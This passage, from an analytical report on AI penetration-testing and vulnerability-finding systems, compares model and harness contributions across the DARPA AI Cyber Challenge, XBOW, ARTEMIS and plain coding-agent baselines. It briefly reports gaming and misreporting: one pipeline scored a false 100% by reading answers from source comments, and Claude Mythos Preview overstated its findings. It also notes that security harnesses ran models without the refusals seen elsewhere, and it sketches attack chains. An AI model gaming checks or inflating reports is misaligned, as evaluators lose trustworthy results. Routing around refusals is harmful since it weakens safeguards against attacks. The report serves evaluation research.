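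The fuzzer did badly in Java partly because the Java projects mostly read structured files and OSS-Fuzz supplies poorer starting inputs for them. Another reason is that many of the planted bugs made the program hang or run out of memory. In PDFBox, which reads PDF files, six such bugs shared one fuzz target, and a bug that was easy to trigger kept stopping the program before the fuzzer could reach the deeper ones.

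The 22 bugs that only the systems found show more clearly what models add. Some needed structured or encoded input, which a model can write but random changes rarely produce. The route to the faulty code was hard to follow in two curl bugs because the program chose which function to call while it was running.

However, 15 of these 22 bugs were in delta tasks, where the system received the code change that introduced the bug. The changes that contained planted bugs ranged from 163 to 1,407 lines, while the projects ranged from about 15,000 to 4.9 million lines. The other seven bugs were in full tasks, and DARPA had sent out an accurate warning about at least one of them, in POI. The final is therefore much stronger evidence that models can find a bug in a recent change than that they can find one somewhere in a large codebase.

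The fuzzing runs had one big advantage over the competition systems because Zhang and colleagues already knew which fuzz targets mattered. The scored projects had 301 fuzz targets in total, with as many as 55 in a single project. A competing system had to divide its computing power among the targets without knowing which ones led to bugs.

On the other hand, the reference fuzzing runs had little computing power. Atlantis planned for 3,000 cores and 12 hours on a full task. Even split equally among Wireshark's 47 fuzz targets, that is about 64 cores each, four times what the reference fuzzer had, for twice as long. Several teams also had much better collections of starting inputs. A larger fuzzing run with those inputs might have found some of the 22 bugs as well, so 34 is not an upper limit on what fuzzing could find.

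BugBuster's result also suggests that conventional methods can be effective at finding vulnerabilities. It relied on fuzzing for its proofs and earned 70.1 discovery points, second to Atlantis's 79.6. But it used models to write starting inputs, and part of its lead over the teams below it came from running longer.

### Patching when the crash is supplied

In the patching experiment described earlier, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval received an input that triggered each crash, so neither agent had to find the bugs. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was older than the best models available to the teams. Zhang and colleagues ran each agent three times on every bug, and two reviewers spent two person-weeks checking the patches.

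Excluding patches that reviewers rejected as incorrect, Claude Code fixed 33 of the 63 bugs and MultiRetrieval fixed 31. Between them, they fixed 36 different bugs. Model fees were about $120 for Claude Code and $222 for MultiRetrieval.

The agents did best when the crash report pointed almost directly at the mistake, such as a missing length check, and struggled when the cause was far from the crash. To stop infinite loops, they often added a fixed limit on repetitions instead of correcting the loop. One patch for systemd removed a call that frees memory, which stopped the crash but created a memory leak. Another, for the image library libavif, produced the wrong colors at the edges of images.

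The seven competition systems together patched 43 bugs, including 16 that neither simple agent could fix. But the simple agents fixed nine that no system did. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of those nine misses to practical problems, such as not finding the crash or having too many crashes to handle at once. For example, in the experiment MultiRetrieval fixed a Wireshark bug that Atlantis, which includes the same agent, did not fix in the final. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes per bug, and compiling Wireshark took most of that time.

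The total of 43 patched vulnerabilities combines the successes of seven systems, so it is too high a bar for one agent. Kim and colleagues, who describe Atlantis's patching system, report that it patched 31 of the 43 vulnerabilities it had to deal with in the final. (This 43 is a separate count from the combined total.) Buttercup patched 19 of the 28 it found. Claude Code fixed slightly more bugs than Atlantis, the winning system, but only because it received all 63 crashes. Atlantis fixed 72% of the bugs it could work on, and Claude Code fixed 52%. Even these rates aren't directly comparable, because they cover different sets of bugs and Atlantis had several newer models to choose from.

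Patch accuracy varied far more across the teams in the final than between Atlantis and Buttercup. All of the patches Artiphishell submitted were valid, compared with 32% of RoboDuck's and 23% of FuzzingBrain's. Artiphishell fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting, which probably helped, but it earned less than a third as many patch points as Atlantis. Most of RoboDuck's and FuzzingBrain's invalid patches came in bursts on one or two projects. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the systems were generating patches in parallel without removing duplicates properly, so the low percentages may be a poor measure of how well their models write patches.

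### Why the ranking does not measure capability

The final had seven phases, each with its own batch of projects. Buttercup showed no activity after the third phase, and RoboDuck showed none after the fourth. Atlantis was already ahead late in the second phase, but it built most of its lead after its closest rivals had stopped working.

| System | Final score | Discovery points | Patch points | Points lost to inaccuracy | Known failure |
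|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | 0.4 | Unavailable for every POI task |
| Buttercup | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | 0.6 | Stopped after the third phase |
| RoboDuck | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | 16.3 | Stopped after the fourth phase |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 13.5 | None identified |
| Artiphishell | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 0.1 | Configuration problem |
| BugBuster | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | 0.3 | Bug in its patch submission |
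| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 | Ran out of memory |

Without the accuracy penalty, RoboDuck would have scored 227.0 points and Buttercup 220.0, so they would have swapped places. BugBuster had a strong discovery score but came sixth because a software error stopped it from submitting most of its patches.

Teams also lost points because of smaller mismatches, on bugs they had found or could have found. One systemd bug crashed the program only on the second run of the same input. The organizers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems ran it only once, got no crash, and discarded a valid proof. Detecting a bug in the video decoder dav1d required a particular sanitizer, which only Buttercup used successfully.

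The Java discovery scores are somewhat more informative, because the organizers released all but one of the Java bugs in the first two phases, when most systems were still running. RoboDuck led with 31.6 points, followed by FuzzingBrain with 29.7 and Atlantis with 27.0. RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain both relied heavily on models to write their proofs, so their lead is weak evidence that model-led designs do better where fuzzing does badly. But Atlantis missed seven of the 23 Java bugs, all those in POI, and could easily have come first without that failure.

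Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have ranked in the top three. The scoring makes this plausible. RoboDuck placed third with a score equal to about 18 bugs proved, patched and linked immediately, or about 35 handled at the last minute. The fuzzer found 34 bugs and the simple agents patched 36, although these are not all the same bugs. But nobody built such a system and ran it under competition conditions. The claim also depends on how often RoboDuck failed, because third place would have required more points if it had kept running.

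### How much to credit to the models

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes one component of a system and measures how much worse it performs. Nobody ran one on the finalists' systems, such as repeating the 48 tasks with their models switched off. The logs from the final can't replace an ablation because teams uploaded only some of them and often didn't record events in order, and because the systems ran many methods at once and shared inputs between those methods.

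Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the 22 additional bugs to language models. They reason that most systems found bugs the reference fuzzer missed, even though nearly all had the same basic fuzzing setup as the reference run and only a few teams had improved their fuzzers without using models. Their clearest case is FuzzingBrain, which used basic fuzzing and relied on models for everything else it did to find bugs.

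This argument does not account for computing power. FuzzingBrain ran on roughly 100 machines, which gave it far more capacity than the reference fuzzer. Atlantis also had conventional tools that could have found some of the bugs, including concolic execution and better sanitizers for Java. But extra computing power would probably not help much with bugs that need a correctly encoded or carefully structured input. Models were probably responsible for most of the 22, but any exact share would be a guess.

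Patching depends much more on models than finding bugs does, because fuzzers do not write patches. The competition systems still needed conventional tools to produce the crashes and test the fixes. Most of the systems also switched between models, so even their patching results can't be attributed to a single model.

The final also can't be used to measure headroom. That would require running the same model on the same bugs in a published evaluation harness, but Zhang and colleagues tested their plain agent only on patching. For finding bugs, the experiments include a baseline with no model, but none with a model working alone. Claude Code, with a shell and the supplied fuzz targets, might therefore have found many of the 22 bugs without the systems that the teams spent two years building.

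## How commercial penetration-testing systems work, and the GPT-5 case

The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge started with source code and earned points for crashes and patches. Commercial penetration-testing systems more often start with a live website, as an outside attacker would, and have to show that an attack works. In August 2025 XBOW, which sells one of these systems, reported that OpenAI's new GPT-5 hacked much better inside XBOW's product than OpenAI's own tests had suggested. XBOW took this as evidence that a good platform brings out abilities that published tests miss. But its experiment measured only the difference between models on a single platform.

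### How XBOW works

A coordinator program runs throughout a test. It records information about the target, prioritizes leads, and splits the work into hundreds of small tasks for short-lived agents. *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*, by XBOW's head of AI (Ziegler, 2026), puts the number of agents in the thousands.

The agents specialize in different classes of flaw, such as cross-site scripting and server-side request forgery. In cross-site scripting, an attacker uses a website to run their own code in another visitor's browser. In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes the server send requests on their behalf. Each agent starts with an empty conversation, so it doesn't inherit another agent's mistakes. If one gets stuck on the fourth step of a 20-step attack, another can start over and may take a different route. In an ExploitBench run, by contrast,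 one model works in a single conversation from start to finish.

Human testers work with a browser and Burp Suite, a program for intercepting and editing web traffic. Both are hard for models to use, so XBOW built its own tools with input and output that suit a model (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*). Some jobs still require clicking on a page, and models differ a lot in how well they do it. *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals* (Ziegler, 2026) reports a test on 200 cases from real login pages, in which Claude Opus 4.6 clicked the right spot 54.5% of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 98.5% of the time. XBOW therefore doesn't use Opus 4.6 for logging in, although it has used the model for other work.

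An agent works in a loop much like the one in an evaluation harness, usually running shell commands or Python scripts. A safety checker checks whether each action could harm the target before the agent takes it, and network controls block the agent from reaching machines outside the agreed scope.

When an agent reports a possible flaw, a separate program called a *validator* tests the exploit. The validator follows fixed rules and does not rely on the judgment of the model that proposed the flaw. In 2025, de Moor and Ziegler reported that GPT-5 sometimes produced cross-site scripting cases that the validator wrongly accepted, so Ziegler's claim that this method results in "zero false positives" is too strong, at least for that year.

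XBOW also attacks each target several times from different angles. As with pass@k, this can find flaws that any single attempt would probably miss, so a customer's test should find more flaws than one would expect from the single-run figures in XBOW's research posts.

Ziegler describes a long attack that XBOW carried out without human help. It began with a minor request-forgery flaw that didn't let the attacker see the server's response. XBOW crafted image files that exploited the way the server's image software read them. The software turned the contents of a private file into the pixel values of an image one pixel high, and XBOW rebuilt the file from those values byte by byte. The attack took 48 steps, most of them simple. It shows that the whole system can sustain a long attack, but a plain agent with the same model might have managed it too.

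### What OpenAI and XBOW reported about GPT-5

The GPT-5 system card describes two kinds of cyber test. The first used more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges, from high-school to professional level. The model worked on a Linux machine with common hacking tools. OpenAI ran 16 attempts per challenge and reported pass@12. GPT-5's reasoning version scored about the same as the earlier o3, which was still the best model on the professional challenges.

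The second test was a cyber range with five scenarios. In one, the model had to break into an online shop's database and then use stolen passwords to move through the network. GPT-5 had 30 trials at each scenario and solved none of them unaided. When given a rough plan of the attack, it occasionally solved two of the easier ones. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 did not reach the company's threshold for high cyber risk.

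XBOW published its results on August 15, 2025. It had replaced the models in its agents with GPT-5 and compared the new version with its previous best setup, an "alloy" of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini inside a single agent.

| Measure | Sonnet/Gemini alloy | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark | 55% | 79% |
| Median iterations to an exploit | 24 | 17 |
| False positives in tests for file-reading flaws | 18% | 0% |
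| Live targets hacked in the same time | Baseline | Nearly twice as many |

The live test used the real websites of companies on HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities. XBOW had run its system there during the Black Hat security conference, and repeated the run a week later with GPT-5. De Moor and Ziegler report that, in a single run, the GPT-5 agent found 70% of the vulnerabilities the old version had found. It also found many new ones, as the old version had found only 23% of the vulnerabilities the GPT-5 agent did.

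The 55% baseline resulted from a change in the platform. *Agents Built From Alloys* (Ziegler, 2025) credits mixing models with raising the success rate from 25% to 40% and then to 55%, with a limit on iterations. That 30-point rise is larger than the 24 points XBOW later gained from GPT-5. But mixing models adds another model as well as another way of using it, so the rise is not purely a platform effect.

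### What the comparison leaves unmeasured

De Moor and Ziegler write that XBOW's system "unlocked" dormant abilities in GPT-5. To measure how much the system added, XBOW would have had to run GPT-5 in a plain agent on the same benchmark. A plain-agent score of 75% would mean the architecture added only 4 points, while a score of 30% would mean it added 49. The published figures are compatible with either, although other researchers have since tested plain agents on a separate benchmark that XBOW made public. Supporting Ziegler's later claim that "the architecture matters as much as the model" would require the same missing experiment.

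XBOW also used a different baseline from OpenAI, finding GPT-5 well ahead of a Sonnet/Gemini alloy, while OpenAI found it level with o3. De Moor and Ziegler say that GPT-5 beat every model they had tried before and that they "didn't get much joy out of o3". So GPT-5 almost certainly beat o3 on XBOW's platform, which means OpenAI's tests missed a real difference between the two models. The size of that difference is unknown without an o3 score from XBOW.

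One likely reason OpenAI missed GPT-5's advantage is that it used pass@12, which counts a task as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. If one model solves a task in 20% of attempts and another in 40%, their chances of at least one success in 12 independent attempts are 93% and 99.8%, so a twofold difference in reliability almost disappears. De Moor and Ziegler found that GPT-5's advantage came partly from finding the same vulnerabilities more consistently, an improvement that pass@12 hides.

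A third test in OpenAI's system card supports this explanation. Pattern Labs, an outside firm, measured average success rates and found that GPT-5 did better than o3, including on challenges that both could solve. With 50 turns per attempt, GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The published assessment thus included some evidence of an improvement that its headline comparison didn't show.

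The tasks were different too. OpenAI's challenges included cryptography and taking apart compiled programs, while XBOW tests web applications. GPT-5 could have improved mainly at web hacking, and an average over all the challenge types might not have shown it.

The cyber range results also suggest that OpenAI hadn't reached the limit of what GPT-5 could do. GPT-5-thinking-mini, a smaller version, did better than the full model. It solved one scenario twice without help, and with hints it became the first model to solve the online shop scenario. OpenAI thought this was probably because the full model typically ran for a shorter time. A setup that kept the full model working longer might have raised its score, even without specialized security tools.

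OpenAI had warned that its results were probably lower bounds and that more scaffolding "could substantially increase observed performance", so the two sets of results are compatible. De Moor and Ziegler quote this warning and say they don't dispute OpenAI's assessment.

GPT-5 also did well at hacking contests without an engineered system. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, entered it in three live capture-the-flag events with previously unpublished challenges. They either pasted the challenges into ChatGPT with a prompt of a few sentences or used Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. GPT-5 placed 25th of 368 active teams in the hardest event and beat at least 90% of teams in the other two. People helped a little by choosing how to enter each challenge and showing ChatGPT the error message when a solution failed. The result shows that GPT-5 had considerable hacking skill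 before anyone put it in a platform like XBOW's. It doesn't contradict OpenAI's comparison, because o3 did not compete and might also have done well.

### Changing the system instead of the model

Researchers at Stanford and two other institutions ran something closer to the missing experiment on a different system, ARTEMIS, which they built. They tested ARTEMIS, other AI agents and ten human professionals on the same university network of about 8,000 machines (Lin, Jones et al., 2025, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*).

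ARTEMIS has a supervisor that keeps notes and a task list, and starts sub-agents to investigate particular machines. A separate component writes instructions for each sub-agent, to keep it from using the wrong tool or procedure. When a sub-agent reports a vulnerability, a *triage module* tries to reproduce it and filters out duplicates and irrelevant findings. At the end of each session, ARTEMIS summarizes its progress, clears the conversation and continues, which lets it run for many hours.

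Lin and colleagues scored each vulnerability on its severity and how hard it was to find and exploit. They counted the first ten hours of each ARTEMIS run and let the other agents run until they stopped.

| System | Model | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Several models as supervisor, Claude Sonnet 4 for sub-agents | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
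| Codex | GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The best human scored 111.4. With GPT-5 as the model throughout, ARTEMIS beat Codex by 14.6 points, which is its architecture residual on this network. CyAgent, a simple research harness for security tasks, did worse than both. ARTEMIS led Codex by only two valid findings, since the percentages work out to six for ARTEMIS and four for Codex. Each score also comes from a single run, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were too small for proper statistical tests.

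Part of the gap comes from running time. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent in just under two hours. ARTEMIS was built partly to keep a model working for ten hours, so it's fair to credit the system with some of the gain. But a much simpler program that told Codex to keep looking might have achieved part of it.

ARTEMIS made almost no difference on CyBench, the collection of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks when run in ARTEMIS and 45.9% when run in CyAgent, a gap of about one task that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They argue that ARTEMIS adds no security knowledge and mainly helps a model plan and keep track of long jobs. A capture-the-flag task on one machine needs little planning or tracking, so it is a poor test of what a coordinator can add.

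Some of the benefit of a harness comes from avoiding refusals rather than adding skill. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 refused to attack the network, and so did MAPTA, another security system, with GPT-5. ARTEMIS used the same models without any refusals.

ARTEMIS could not operate a graphical browser, so it missed a serious flaw in a remote-control tool that 80% of the human testers found. But it exploited an old server that the humans gave up on because their browsers refused to load its page. ARTEMIS reached the page with a text command that ignored the server's outdated encryption. When Lin and colleagues later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, it found each of them at least once. It seems to have had more trouble noticing these flaws than exploiting them.

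Anthropic's work on searching source code is a more dramatic example of what coordination can add. CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* reports that agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, while agents that shared information found 266. The coordinated group apparently used 27 million tokens against 6.5 million, but still found about three times as many vulnerabilities per token. But the separate agents were told to search the core directories, so they may also have covered less of the code.

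### Why a platform may suit some models better

GPT-5 may have been a better hacker than its predecessors in any harness, or it may have fitted XBOW's platform unusually well. Statisticians call the second possibility an *interaction*, because the effect of changing the model depends on the system around it. With *S* again standing for the score, and the tasks and budget held fixed, the interaction is

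[*S*(GPT-5, XBOW) − *S*(alloy, XBOW)] − [*S*(GPT-5, plain) − *S*(alloy, plain)].

XBOW measured a 24-point lead for GPT-5 on its platform (79 versus 55). If GPT-5 also led by 24 points in a plain agent, the platform would help both models equally and the interaction would be zero. If the two models tied in a plain agent, GPT-5's whole lead would depend on the platform.

De Moor and Ziegler believe that GPT-5 must have much greater security expertise than OpenAI's tests showed, but they also suggest that it suits their system partly because of the way it reasons. Early reasoning models did worse than ordinary ones on XBOW's platform because they tried to work out the answer before looking at the target. One agent running DeepSeek R1 thought for many minutes before sending a single request, then wrote an elaborate exploit in which every web address was wrong. GPT-5 was better at combining exploration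 with planning.

The other reason is that GPT-5 writes long, correct sequences of shell commands, often exploring the site and preparing the next attack in a single iteration. This probably helped because iterations were limited. The fall from 24 to 17 iterations is also hard to interpret, because each of GPT-5's iterations may have contained more work.

When XBOW tested Opus 4.7 in April 2026, the model found noticeably fewer vulnerabilities than its predecessor in a fixed number of replies. It was taking smaller steps, and it did better than its predecessor when Ziegler compared the two by tokens instead. The team also began testing a new prompt that asked for more ambitious actions. So even a company that tests models all the time can badly underrate one by choosing the wrong kind of budget.

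The ARTEMIS results also suggest that which model performs best may depend on the system it runs in. GPT-5 beat a mix of Claude and Gemini on XBOW's platform, but in ARTEMIS it scored far below a mix of mostly Claude models. This is only a hint, because the mixes, targets and scoring all differed, and ARTEMIS ran only once in each configuration.

Ethiack's *Strategy is Key* offers a cleaner test, using the company's commercial penetration-testing system, Hackian, which separates planning an attack from carrying it out. When GPT-5.6 Terra did both jobs, it had the worst overall results of the models tested because it missed too many vulnerabilities. When Claude Opus 5 planned the attacks and GPT-5.6 Terra carried them out, the combined results of three runs came close to those of Opus 5 doing both jobs. GPT-5.6 Terra could clearly carry out attacks, but its score when it did both jobs didn't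 reflect that. None of the pairs beat Opus 5 alone.

### XBOW's tests in 2026

OpenAI's 2025 results for GPT-5 describe a model from what is now an earlier generation. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both beaten the AI Security Institute's hardest range. XBOW's own tests showed rapid progress during the first half of the year.

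XBOW's main benchmark consists of open-source web applications in which XBOW once found a real vulnerability, kept at the vulnerable version. This works well for comparing models, but because XBOW has already found every flaw in the set, the benchmark can't show what the whole platform tends to miss.

*GPT-5.5* (Ziegler, 2026) reported in April that GPT-5.5 missed 10% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 18% for Opus 4.6 and 40% for GPT-5. GPT-5's pass rate the previous August was 79%, which would mean a miss rate of 21% rather than 40%. XBOW must have changed the tasks, the limits or the way it counts, so the 2025 and 2026 figures don't form a single trend. *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* (Ford, 2026) announced in June that GPT-5.5 had become part of the product and that it cut misses by 75% against GPT-5 and 44% against Opus 4.6. These reductions are calculated from the April figures, not from a second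 test.

GPT-5.5 without the source code did better than GPT-5 with it. When GPT-5.5 also had the code, it found so many vulnerabilities that Ziegler said that part of the benchmark was no longer useful. Its main weakness was that it sometimes kept going when it should have given up, though it did this only half as often as earlier GPT models.

*Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026), published in May, describes a ten-person team's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. On a web benchmark that allowed 80 actions per attempt, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both had the source code. If Opus 4.6 missed 18% on this benchmark too, Mythos Preview missed about 10%, roughly the same as GPT-5.5. The team tried Mythos Preview both in Claude Code and on XBOW's platform, but the benchmark figures are for XBOW's agents, so they still don't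 show how much the platform adds.

Mythos Preview was best at reading code and weaker at confirming that an exploit worked. It rejected false alarms well but sometimes also rejected real vulnerabilities because the evidence didn't meet the exact wording of its instructions. It also tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings. When asked whether scripts were safe to run on a customer's site, it was right 77.8% of the time, versus 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 90.1% for the much smaller Haiku 4.5. XBOW had tuned the prompts for Haiku, so the comparison with Opus is fairer. Other security companies also found that the newest models needed help with judgment and did best alongside experienced researchers, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

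One of the Mythos tests did change the setup while keeping the model the same. XBOW removed access to the live site in one version and to the source code in another. Removing the live site reduced performance more, even though every vulnerability in the set was visible in the code. This is good evidence that a model needs to test suspected vulnerabilities on a running target. But a plain agent with a shell can also send requests to a website, so the test provides little evidence about the value of XBOW's coordinator or specialized agents.

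XBOW's *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026) covers tests from January to July and includes cheaper models such as GLM-5.2, Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1. Ziegler told CyberScoop that half a year earlier an open model would have got lost on a long, complex task. By the summer, the cheaper models could keep working long enough that extra running time sometimes let them outperform the most advanced ones.

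## Separating the model's contribution from the system's

XBOW's GPT-5 results did not include a comparison with a plain agent, and nobody reran the AI Cyber Challenge systems without their models. Several teams have published one of these two comparisons for other systems, but apparently nobody has published both for the same system.

### Two controls

In the earlier notation, the architecture residual is

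*R* = *S*(*m*, system, *b*) − *S*(*m*, plain, *b*).

The other control is the same system with its model removed. Call the points it loses the *removal loss*:

*L* = *S*(*m*, system, *b*) − *S*(no model, system, *b*).

*R* is what the machinery adds to the model, and *L* is what the model adds to the machinery. They are not shares of the system's score, so they need not add up to it. In the invented example from the first section, the system solves 60 of 100 tasks, the plain agent solves 40 and the conventional tools alone solve 30. *R* is therefore 20 points and *L* is 30, which add up to 50, while the system's score is 60.

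The totals also don't show how many tasks need the model and the tools together. If the system solves everything that either part can solve alone, the answer depends on how much the two sets of tasks overlap. If the plain agent's 40 tasks include all 30 that the tools solve, the other 20 of the system's 60 need the combination. If the two sets share only 10 tasks, they cover all 60 and no task needs it. Evaluators need task-by-task results to tell these cases apart.

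In many systems a model makes all the decisions, so the system can't run without it. Evaluators can substitute a weak model, but the result is harder to interpret. If the weak model can't write tool commands in the required format, the tools never start, and the drop in score overstates the strong model's contribution. The drop understates that contribution if the weak model does some useful work.

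Both differences can also mislead if the two runs differ in other ways.

| What differs | How it misleads | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | The system may win because it spent more | Give both the same money or tokens |
| Attempts | The best of several tries beats a single try | Use the same number of attempts for both |
| Tools | A fuzzer or browser may matter more than the coordination around it | Give the plain agent the same tools |
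| Familiarity with the tasks | Builders may have tuned the system on the benchmark, or the model may have seen the tasks in training | Use new tasks |

### Plain coding agents on XBOW's public benchmark

*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) estimated the residual for two security systems using XBOW's public benchmark of 104 small web applications. Each application has a hidden flag that an agent can reach only by carrying out a full attack. Dhakal and colleagues planted a new random flag for every run, so a model couldn't succeed by remembering an old one.

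To find the strongest plain agent, they first ran three general coding agents twice on each of the 104 tasks, using GPT-5 with a limit of $0.75 per task.

| Agent | Solved in pass 1 | Solved in pass 2 | Solved in either | Solved in both | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 | $12.00 |

The other two agents cost less than half as much as Codex because they stopped sooner on many of the tasks they failed. Dhakal and colleagues used Codex as the baseline and compared it with the published scores of two systems that used the same or a similar model.

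MAPTA, the system that refused to attack the university network in the ARTEMIS study, uses one agent to coordinate, others to run commands, and another to check that each exploit works. PentestGPT V2 has 38 purpose-built tools and a memory. It estimates how hard each task is and searches a tree of possible attacks.

| Model | Security system's published score | Plain Codex, average of two passes | Residual | Plain Codex, solved in either pass |
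|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | MAPTA: 76.9% | 67.3% | 9.6 points | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | PentestGPT V2: 85.0% | 79.8% | 5.2 points | 88.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 92.3% | None | 95.2% |

These residuals depend heavily on the baseline. MAPTA's residual would have been about 24 points against OpenCode and about 27 against Pi. A builder who compared the same system with a mediocre coding agent could claim almost three times as much credit for it.

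Chance also affects the scores. Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 tasks in each of two passes, but 22 tasks had different results the second time. By a rough calculation, that means a single pass's score varies randomly by about three tasks either way (one standard deviation). If the security systems vary about as much, MAPTA's lead of ten tasks is probably real, but PentestGPT V2's lead of about five could be luck.

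Two passes of plain Codex together solved one more task than MAPTA and about four more than PentestGPT V2. The comparison isn't fair, because the security systems might also have gained from a second attempt. The two GPT-5 passes cost $55, while MAPTA reported $21 for the whole benchmark. Even a single pass of Codex cost more per task than MAPTA, at $0.27 against $0.21. Codex spent $0.51 on average on each GPT-5 task it failed and $0.15 on each it solved, so a system that stops early on dead ends could save a lot of money without being any better at hacking.

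PentestGPT V2's reported median cost was $0.18 per task, compared with an average of $0.49 for plain Codex with GPT-5.2. These figures are hard to compare because a few expensive failures raise an average much more than a median.

Dhakal and colleagues also tried adding security instructions to Codex, but it performed worse. It solved 64 and 58 tasks in two passes with a detailed prompt for each task, and 60 and 68 with the instructions in the system prompt. Both versions cost about $5 more per pass than the default.

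Newer models helped far more than either security system did. Plain Codex gained 25 percentage points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, reaching 92.3%, slightly above the 91% that PentestGPT V2 reports with Claude Opus 4.5. Dhakal and colleagues raised the spending limit for the newer models, to $1.50 per task for GPT-5.2 and $5 for GPT-5.5, but this explains only part of the gain, since GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the 104 tasks for under $0.75 each and used about a third as many tokens as GPT-5.2.

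The high score makes an architecture's contribution harder to measure. If a plain agent solves 92.3% of the tasks, no system can have a residual above 7.7 points. A small residual could mean that GPT-5.5 no longer benefits from the extra components, or that the benchmark has too few hard tasks to show a benefit.

Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun MAPTA or PentestGPT V2, so the residuals also include differences in budget, reasoning settings and the benchmark itself. About 40 of the applications needed repairs before they would run, so the other teams may have faced slightly different tasks. The benchmark is public, and a model could have learned how the applications work even though the flags are random. That would help the newest models most and might account for some of GPT-5.5's lead. All the plain agents used OpenAI models, which may have favored OpenAI's Codex.

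### When the security harness does worse

A specialized harness can also have a negative residual. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one mid-level model, alias2-mini, in five harnesses on 33 tasks from CyBench. The model solved 15 tasks in each of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. It solved 10 in Mistral Vibe, another coding agent, and 10 in GCAI, a minimal security agent. It solved 7 in CAI, an established security framework.

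CAI had a cap of $10 and 100 turns per run, so its low score partly reflects a smaller budget. But spending doesn't fully explain the scores, since Claude Code cost $5,122 over the 33 tasks and Codex cost $1,713 for the same number of solutions.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran four of the harnesses side by side. Together, the four solved 17 different tasks without communicating and 19 when they could share notes while they worked. The researchers credit the shared notes, but the two additional solutions match an increase in CAI's count from two to four, and CAI neither read nor wrote any notes. Each setup also ran only once, so luck is a more likely explanation. The paper also has inconsistencies, such as giving GCAI's total as 10 in one place and 17 in another.

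### A pipeline that barely needed its model

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the opposite extreme, with a model small enough to run on a laptop. Riegler and colleagues wrote a 550-line C program and planted nine vulnerabilities in it, each of a different type. They then built a pipeline around the model, LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking, which has 1.2 billion parameters.

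The pipeline first searches the source code for suspicious text patterns and uses seven agents, all running the small model, to flag potentially vulnerable lines. It then fuzzes the program with a sanitizer, starting from inputs the researchers wrote by hand. The pipeline found all nine vulnerabilities in about four minutes.

Riegler and colleagues then switched off the handwritten inputs, the pattern search and a step that corrected the model's labels. The model had to write its own fuzzing inputs, and none caused a crash. Some contained placeholder text instead of data. The model pointed to two of the nine vulnerable lines but named the right type of flaw for only one. It scored 2 of 9 if pointing to the line counted as a finding, and 0 of 9 if a crash was required.

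The gap of 78 to 100 points is much larger than the residuals on the XBOW benchmark, but the pipeline had an unusual advantage because Riegler and colleagues developed it over five versions against the same nine bugs. One early version scored a false 100% because it read the answers from comments in the source code. Riegler and colleagues accept that the score of 9 out of 9 is weak evidence about other software, and they base their argument on the gap instead. But the tuning inflates the gap too, since the higher score comes from a pipeline fitted to these bugs.

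They also didn't run the pipeline without the model, but their breakdown by component suggests that it would have done almost as well. The text patterns and handwritten inputs account for seven of the nine bugs, and a search for risky arithmetic found another. The model spotted the last, a password written into the code, but so did a simple text search. The loss from removing the model could therefore be close to zero, smaller than in DARPA's final, where fuzzing alone could find about three-fifths of the bugs that the systems found.

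A frontier model in the same pipeline might have found many of the bugs without the handcrafted parts. The experiment shows that a system's score can come almost entirely from its conventional tools, but not how often this happens in systems with stronger models.

### Automated searches for a better harness

Some researchers now have a model write and test new harnesses. This lets them try far more designs than people could write by hand, while keeping the model that does the tasks fixed.

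*Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* (Liu, Shou et al., 2026) presents AgentFlow, which treats a harness as a program that specifies each agent's role, instructions and tools, and how the agents pass information to each other. A model proposes a harness, AgentFlow runs it, and the model uses the output, crashes and code coverage to diagnose what went wrong and propose another. An automatic check discards about a fifth of the proposals as malformed, for example because an agent's instructions refer to information that no other agent supplies.

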